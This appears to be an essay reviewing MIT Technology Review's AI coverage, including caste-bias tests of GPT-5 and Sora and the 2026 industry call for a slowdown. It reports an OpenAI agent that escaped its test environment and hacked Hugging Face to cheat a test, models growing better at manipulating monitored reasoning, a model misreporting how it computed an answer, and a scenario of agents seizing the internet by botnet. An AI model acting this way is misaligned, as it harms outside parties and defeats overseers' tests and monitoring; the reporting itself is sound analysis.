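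Willison objected instead to the article's claim that AI hardware had caused data centres' electricity use to double between 2017 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of that growth came before the boom in the chatbots and image generators the article was about.

### Caste bias in GPT-5 and Sora

On 1 October 2025 the magazine published Nilesh Christopher's *OpenAI Is Huge in India. Its Models Are Steeped in Caste Bias*. Caste is a hereditary hierarchy that has long determined people's status in South Asia. Brahmins are traditionally at the top and Dalits, once called untouchables, are at the bottom. Altman had described India as OpenAI's second-largest market.

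Christopher began with Dhiraj Singha, a sociologist who had asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application. ChatGPT also changed his surname from Singha, which signals a Dalit background, to Sharma, which Indians associate with privileged castes.

To find out whether this was an accident, Christopher worked with Jay Chooi, a Harvard student who researches AI safety. They gave GPT-5, the model then behind ChatGPT, 105 sentences from Indian-BhED, a set of test sentences about Indian stereotypes compiled by University of Oxford researchers. Each sentence had a blank to fill with "Dalit" or "Brahmin". GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them (76 per cent), such as "Dalit" for a sewage cleaner and "Brahmin" for a clever man.

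Chance can't explain this result. A model choosing at random would pick the stereotype about 52 times, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 80 is more than five standard deviations above what chance would produce. The choices are harder to interpret. Caste discrimination has forced many Dalits into cleaning sewers, so a model that completes that sentence with "Dalit" may be reproducing a fact about Indian society. The stereotype of the clever Brahmin has no such factual basis. The 76 per cent figure combines both kinds of sentence, and it doesn't measure how often caste bias appears in ordinary conversations, because the Oxford researchers wrote the sentences to bring out stereotypes.

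Christopher also ran the test on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to complete 42 per cent of the sentences. GPT-5 almost never refused. This is a step backwards for users, who now get an insulting sentence where the older model would have declined. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 had absorbed more prejudice, because GPT-4o's refusals limited how many stereotyped answers it could give. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a study of ways to reduce such bias, found that GPT-4o still favoured Brahmins and other dominant castes over Dalits, so its refusals may have hidden an existing bias.

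The second half of the investigation covered Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which also makes still images. Christopher and Chooi examined 400 images and 200 videos, made from short prompts about people, jobs, houses and behaviour. Sora showed light-skinned priests in white performing rituals for the prompt "a Brahmin job", and dark-skinned men in stained clothes, holding brooms or standing in manholes, for "a Dalit job". Some of the images for "a Dalit behavior" contained only animals, including Dalmatians.

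The dogs are the most shocking result and the hardest to interpret. People have long insulted Dalits by comparing them to animals, and Sora may have learned this association from its training data. But "Dalit" and "Dalmatian" also start with the same letters, and Sora may have confused the rare word with the common one. The images of jobs don't have this ambiguity, because Sora added skin colour and dirt that the prompt didn't mention.

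OpenAI didn't answer Christopher's questions about the findings. It referred him to published information about how it had trained and evaluated Sora.

Academic work supports Christopher's main conclusion but suggests that a choice between two words is a narrow test. *DECASTE* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, found caste stereotypes in all nine language models it covered. It compared five caste groups and criticised earlier research for reducing caste to Brahmins and Dalits, which leaves out most of the hierarchy. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), researchers had models rate possible marriages. Ratings fell as the distance between the partners' castes grew, and fell most for Dalit candidates. OpenAI's GPT, though, gave a bonus for marrying within one's caste that was several times larger than its penalty for being Dalit, a pattern that Christopher's method could not have detected.

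In July 2026 the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, an audit of three rival models, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose surnames from dominant castes. When the prompt was about manual scavenging, the illegal but persistent practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok supplied a surname tied to the communities forced to do it. While polishing a researcher's email, Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" from his description of himself, much as ChatGPT had changed Singha's name. The audit gives examples but not the number of times each prompt was run, and Claude kept "Dalit" in one case and dropped it in another, so the audit can't show which company does better.

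The closest thing to a retest of OpenAI's models is *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which hints at caste through cues and scores how far a model leans towards the stereotype when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer, with zero meaning no lean. Open-weight models averaged 0.60 on caste, the worst result for any kind of bias in the study. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of the model Christopher tested, scored no higher than 0.25 on any kind of bias. That seems much milder than the 76 per cent in Christopher's test, but in this kind of test a model can answer that it doesn't know, while Christopher's sentences offered only "Dalit" or "Brahmin".

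## How does the magazine judge what AI companies say about safety and danger?

The energy and caste investigations relied on tests that the reporters could run, but they can measure much less when someone warns that AI may soon cause a catastrophe. The magazine's writers have mostly judged such warnings by asking who makes them, what that person stands to gain and whether events so far support them. Will Douglas Heaven, the senior AI editor, did this in September 2026 in *The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?* "Doomer" is a half-mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster.

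### The call for a slowdown

Heaven was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. The essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that by Monday other AI leaders had joined the call, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Musk, who had doubted Amodei on safety in 2020, now wrote that Amodei was right.

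Heaven found this agreement hard to believe, since Musk and Altman had been attacking each other in court only months before. The magazine's official Japanese edition ran his article under the headline *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*, which describes the agreement between such bitter rivals as unnatural. He traced the alarm to a hacking attack by OpenAI's agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. He thought the attack happened because OpenAI had trained its models badly, and did not show that models had become too clever to control. He argued that a slowdown would therefore mainly give the labs time to fix their own mistakes, and that real safety would depend on their being open about what they do.

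The attack happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking skills. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), the agent worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had the answers to the test. It then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to cheat. OpenAI described the agent as "hyperfocused" on its score.

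Much of what came out later fits Heaven's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report in which OpenAI admitted that it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. So the lab responsible for the attack was already slowing development to fix its own systems more than three weeks before Amodei's essay.

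### Can a training flaw be reassuring?

Heaven's contrast between badly trained models and overly clever ones is less convincing. Nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to hack another company, so a training flaw that produces this behaviour is also an alignment failure. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* similarly argues that the agent pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Safety researchers have warned about this kind of failure for decades.

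The flaw in its training explains why the agent tried to cheat. The attempt worked because the agent was also skilled enough to escape a test environment, guess correctly where the answers were and get past another company's defences. A weaker model with the same flaw would have failed, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

Amodei conceded that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but argued that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The timing is the weakest part of his argument because it assumes that capabilities will keep growing very fast and that defences won't keep up.

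Amodei denied that the flaw Heaven diagnosed was peculiar to OpenAI. He wrote that similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, an admission that reflects badly on his own company. Heaven's diagnosis would still be reassuring if the flaw were easy to find and confined to OpenAI, since one company could then fix it while the others carried on.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave reasons to doubt that such flaws are easy to find. In his essay "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He also said that one of OpenAI's main safety tools, which monitors the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, was becoming less reliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating that reasoning.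 The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), a critical blog post about the essay, points out that on the same day OpenAI boasted that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked.

Others besides Heaven also resisted the more dramatic accounts of the attack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written a hugely popular summary in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to the language, as did the neuroscientist Anil Seth. The same objection applies to Amodei's essay, which describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. But Amodei's argument doesn't need this language, because software can do great damage without being devoted to anything. Seth himself agreed that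 the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that labs must get much better at testing and containing them.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shared Heaven's suspicion about motives, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The company had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

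*Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (Tangermann, 2026) collected further explanations. The technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols suggested that a slowdown would stop smaller American rivals from catching up and save OpenAI money on research. The writer Cory Doctorow thought the industry and the press might be exaggerating how dangerous the hacks had been.

Amodei came close to confirming part of this when he wrote that if the labs slowed down together, they could do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible thing to tell competitors whose agreement he needs, but it is also what a market leader would want.

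The suspicion fits the timing less well. In January 2026 Amodei had published a 38-page essay, the subject of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warning of a "real danger" of civilisation-scale damage. In 2023 he, Altman and Hassabis had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Heaven had reported. So the "doomer turn" in Heaven's title was mostly a change in the remedy they proposed. They had called AI dangerous for years while building it as fast as they could, and now they said they wanted to build it more slowly.

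Some of the alarm came from people with no company to protect. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic shortly before, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10 per cent. His resignation doesn't make his estimate right, but it is hard to explain as marketing for Anthropic.

Amodei also said he had not wanted a slowdown earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he thought that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers Heaven's complaint that a slowdown would mainly help the labs clean up after themselves,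 because if bad training makes the models dangerous, learning to train them properly is safety work.

The two men were closer on transparency than Heaven's title suggests. The first step in Amodei's plan was for each lab to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. It can't take the later steps alone, because they require coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

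In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work. He proposed a law that would require them at other labs and limit how far AI could be used to improve itself. He still rejected a complete pause as unworkable and undesirable. Anthropic had said in October that it could not veto the evaluators' reports but could insist on narrow redactions. Those terms gave the evaluators much more freedom than OpenAI gave Hao in 2019, when its staff chose what she saw and whom she met. But Anthropic still chose its evaluators and could change the terms, which is the problem Karpf had raised.

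### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Heaven had already expressed much of this scepticism in an October 2025 essay for MIT Technology Review's series "The New Conspiracy Age", where he argued that AGI was "a lot like a conspiracy theory". He meant that the idea is flexible enough to survive failed predictions, that its believers think they see a truth hidden from everyone else, and that it promises salvation. He conceded that the comparison was imperfect and that AI researchers had achieved remarkable things.

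Heaven's best evidence concerned the definition of AGI. Shane Legg, who suggested the term and later co-founded DeepMind, told him he had no especially clear definition in mind at the time and hadn't felt he needed one. In 2023 Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted through the definitions people had proposed since. Some required a machine to learn, others to make money or even to have a body. A prediction that AGI will arrive is hard to disprove when nobody agrees on what it is. Heaven also noted that when GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, believers postponed their predicted dates.

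The essay treats the three big labs much alike. Heaven quoted Amodei, Hassabis and Altman promising extraordinary benefits from AI, then noted that all three had also warned of human extinction. He was hardest on Altman, who had said in a television interview that without enormous new data centres people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education, and who announced a few weeks later that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations.

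The essay draws mainly on public statements for the views of the labs' leaders, and on interviews from earlier years for those of their scientists. Heaven sought new comment from people outside the big labs, most of them academics, including a philosopher, a sociologist and a researcher who had studied a group whose members believed they were immortal. Several thought that talk of AGI did harm whether or not AGI ever arrived. Tina Law, who studies technology policy, worried that lobbying about extinction was distracting politicians from inequality. The AI scientist Christopher Symons regretted the money that could have gone to problems people already know how to solve.

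The comparison with conspiracy theories helps explain why people find AGI attractive, but it is very little help in judging whether AGI is possible, since people can believe something true for bad reasons. When Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher who thinks AGI may be about five years away, that his view was an article of faith, Krueger called this "completely backwards". To him, the leap of faith was to assume that AGI won't happen. Someone who postpones a forecast after a disappointing product may be making excuses or honestly responding to new evidence.

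Heaven's complaint about vagueness doesn't apply to the warning Amodei gave a year later. Amodei named a kind of attack, a scale of damage and a period that ends in September 2027, so people will be able to tell if he was wrong.

### Hype and the people who fear AI

In December 2025 the magazine published a package of articles about inflated expectations of AI. Its awards entry, MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction*, describes an attempt to avoid both scaremongering and boosterism. Heaven wrote the introduction. James O'Donnell, one of the two reporters on the energy investigation, examined Altman through his own words because they had often set the terms of discussion about AI. Other contributors looked at whether AI makes programmers more productive, whether it will replace lawyers and what an AI bubble would look like.

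Like Hao, O'Donnell compared what OpenAI's leaders had said with other material. Hao used internal documents. Altman's collected statements can show that he promises too much or contradicts himself, but finding out whether a particular warning about AI is true requires other evidence.

The package also included the views of people Heaven had criticized. He had written that a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on developing advanced AI, made wild claims with little evidence. The magazine invited the journalist Garrison Lovely to contribute, and he interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Lovely writes in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the piece began as a feature and became a collection of interviews.

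Lovely's piece was timely, because Trump administration officials were using the disappointment over GPT-5 to argue that the doomers had been wrong. His interviewees denied it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told him that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence", and Toner said that AGI within even 30 years would be a very big deal. This answers Heaven's essay better than Krueger's response does, because if AGI is dangerous whenever it comes, a missed date shows only that someone predicted the date badly. The weakness of the format is that the experts spoke "in their own words", so readers heard each case at its strongest, without the close questioning that Hao gave Brockman and Sutskever.

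AI kept improving quickly in 2026, despite the doubts in Heaven's essay and in the mood around the package. It also improved faster than some of the doomers had expected. Most of those Lovely spoke to had slightly lengthened their forecasts during 2025, but by autumn 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to advance "drastically faster" because it was helping to build its own successors, a process Heaven had presented a year earlier as part of the AGI believers' mythology.

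### Reporting on the labs' own research

The magazine's writers are gentler when they cover research. In March 2025 Heaven wrote *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model*, about a technique for following the steps inside Anthropic's model Claude as it produces an answer. Interpretability research like this tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

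That result matters for safety because it means a model can give a right answer and a false explanation of how it got there. Nearly everything in the article came from Anthropic, mostly from one of its researchers, Joshua Batson. Heaven also quoted two academics who had not taken part, Jack Merullo of Brown University and Eden Biran of Tel Aviv University. Both praised the work, but neither had repeated it. Batson gave the most useful caution, saying the team might be seeing only a few per cent of what goes on inside the model.

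Scott J. Mulligan's *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's "mind"* (November 2024) treated DeepMind similarly. It covered Gemma Scope, a set of tools that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can recognise, such as the idea of a dog. Mulligan's main source was Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team. He also quoted Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform that had worked with DeepMind to build a public demonstration of Gemma Scope, so it was not a disinterested source. But DeepMind had released the tools for anyone to use, so outsiders could check the claims themselves, which they could not do with Claude because Anthropic keeps it private.

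The magazine treats OpenAI's research in much the same way. In December 2025 Heaven reported on an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model to admit when it had broken its instructions. He relied mainly on Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, but included a warning from Naomi Saphra of Harvard that nobody can fully trust a model's account of its own behaviour. Her warning is tougher than anything the outsiders said about Anthropic, but three articles are too few to show a bias for or against any lab.

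The larger difference is between investigations of a lab and stories about a new technique. Hao investigated OpenAI as an institution, using its documents and insiders. A reporter covering a new technique starts with the lab's paper and scientists, and an outside expert has perhaps a few days to comment. Readers can learn from such a story whether the research is interesting, but this kind of reporting is poorly suited to finding out whether the lab uses the technique when a product is due.

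### Advertising and outside funding

The magazine has financial ties to the industry it covers. In the January/February 2026 issue, MIT Technology Review (2026) printed an advertisement for Infosys Topaz, a range of AI services for businesses, next to the list of its editors. An advertiser like this benefits if readers believe that AI is useful and safe to adopt. Within weeks of that issue, the magazine also published a package of articles arguing that companies had oversold AI, so the advertising had evidently not kept scepticism out.

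The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for journalists to work in newsrooms, also supports some of the magazine's reporting. Michelle Kim, who wrote the article about lawyers for "Hype Correction", was one of its reporting fellows. A funder can influence coverage through the people it selects, even if it never sees a draft. The magazine named the fellowship in its awards entry. Kim concluded that AI was not yet ready to replace lawyers and might never be, which neither promotes the technology nor warns of catastrophe.

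The Japanese edition, which the publisher Kadokawa runs, places a three-point summary credited to Claude 3 above Heaven's article on the slowdown. Anthropic makes Claude 3, and the article criticises Anthropic's chief executive. The summary includes Heaven's harshest point, that a slowdown is mostly a chance for the labs to clean up their own disorder.
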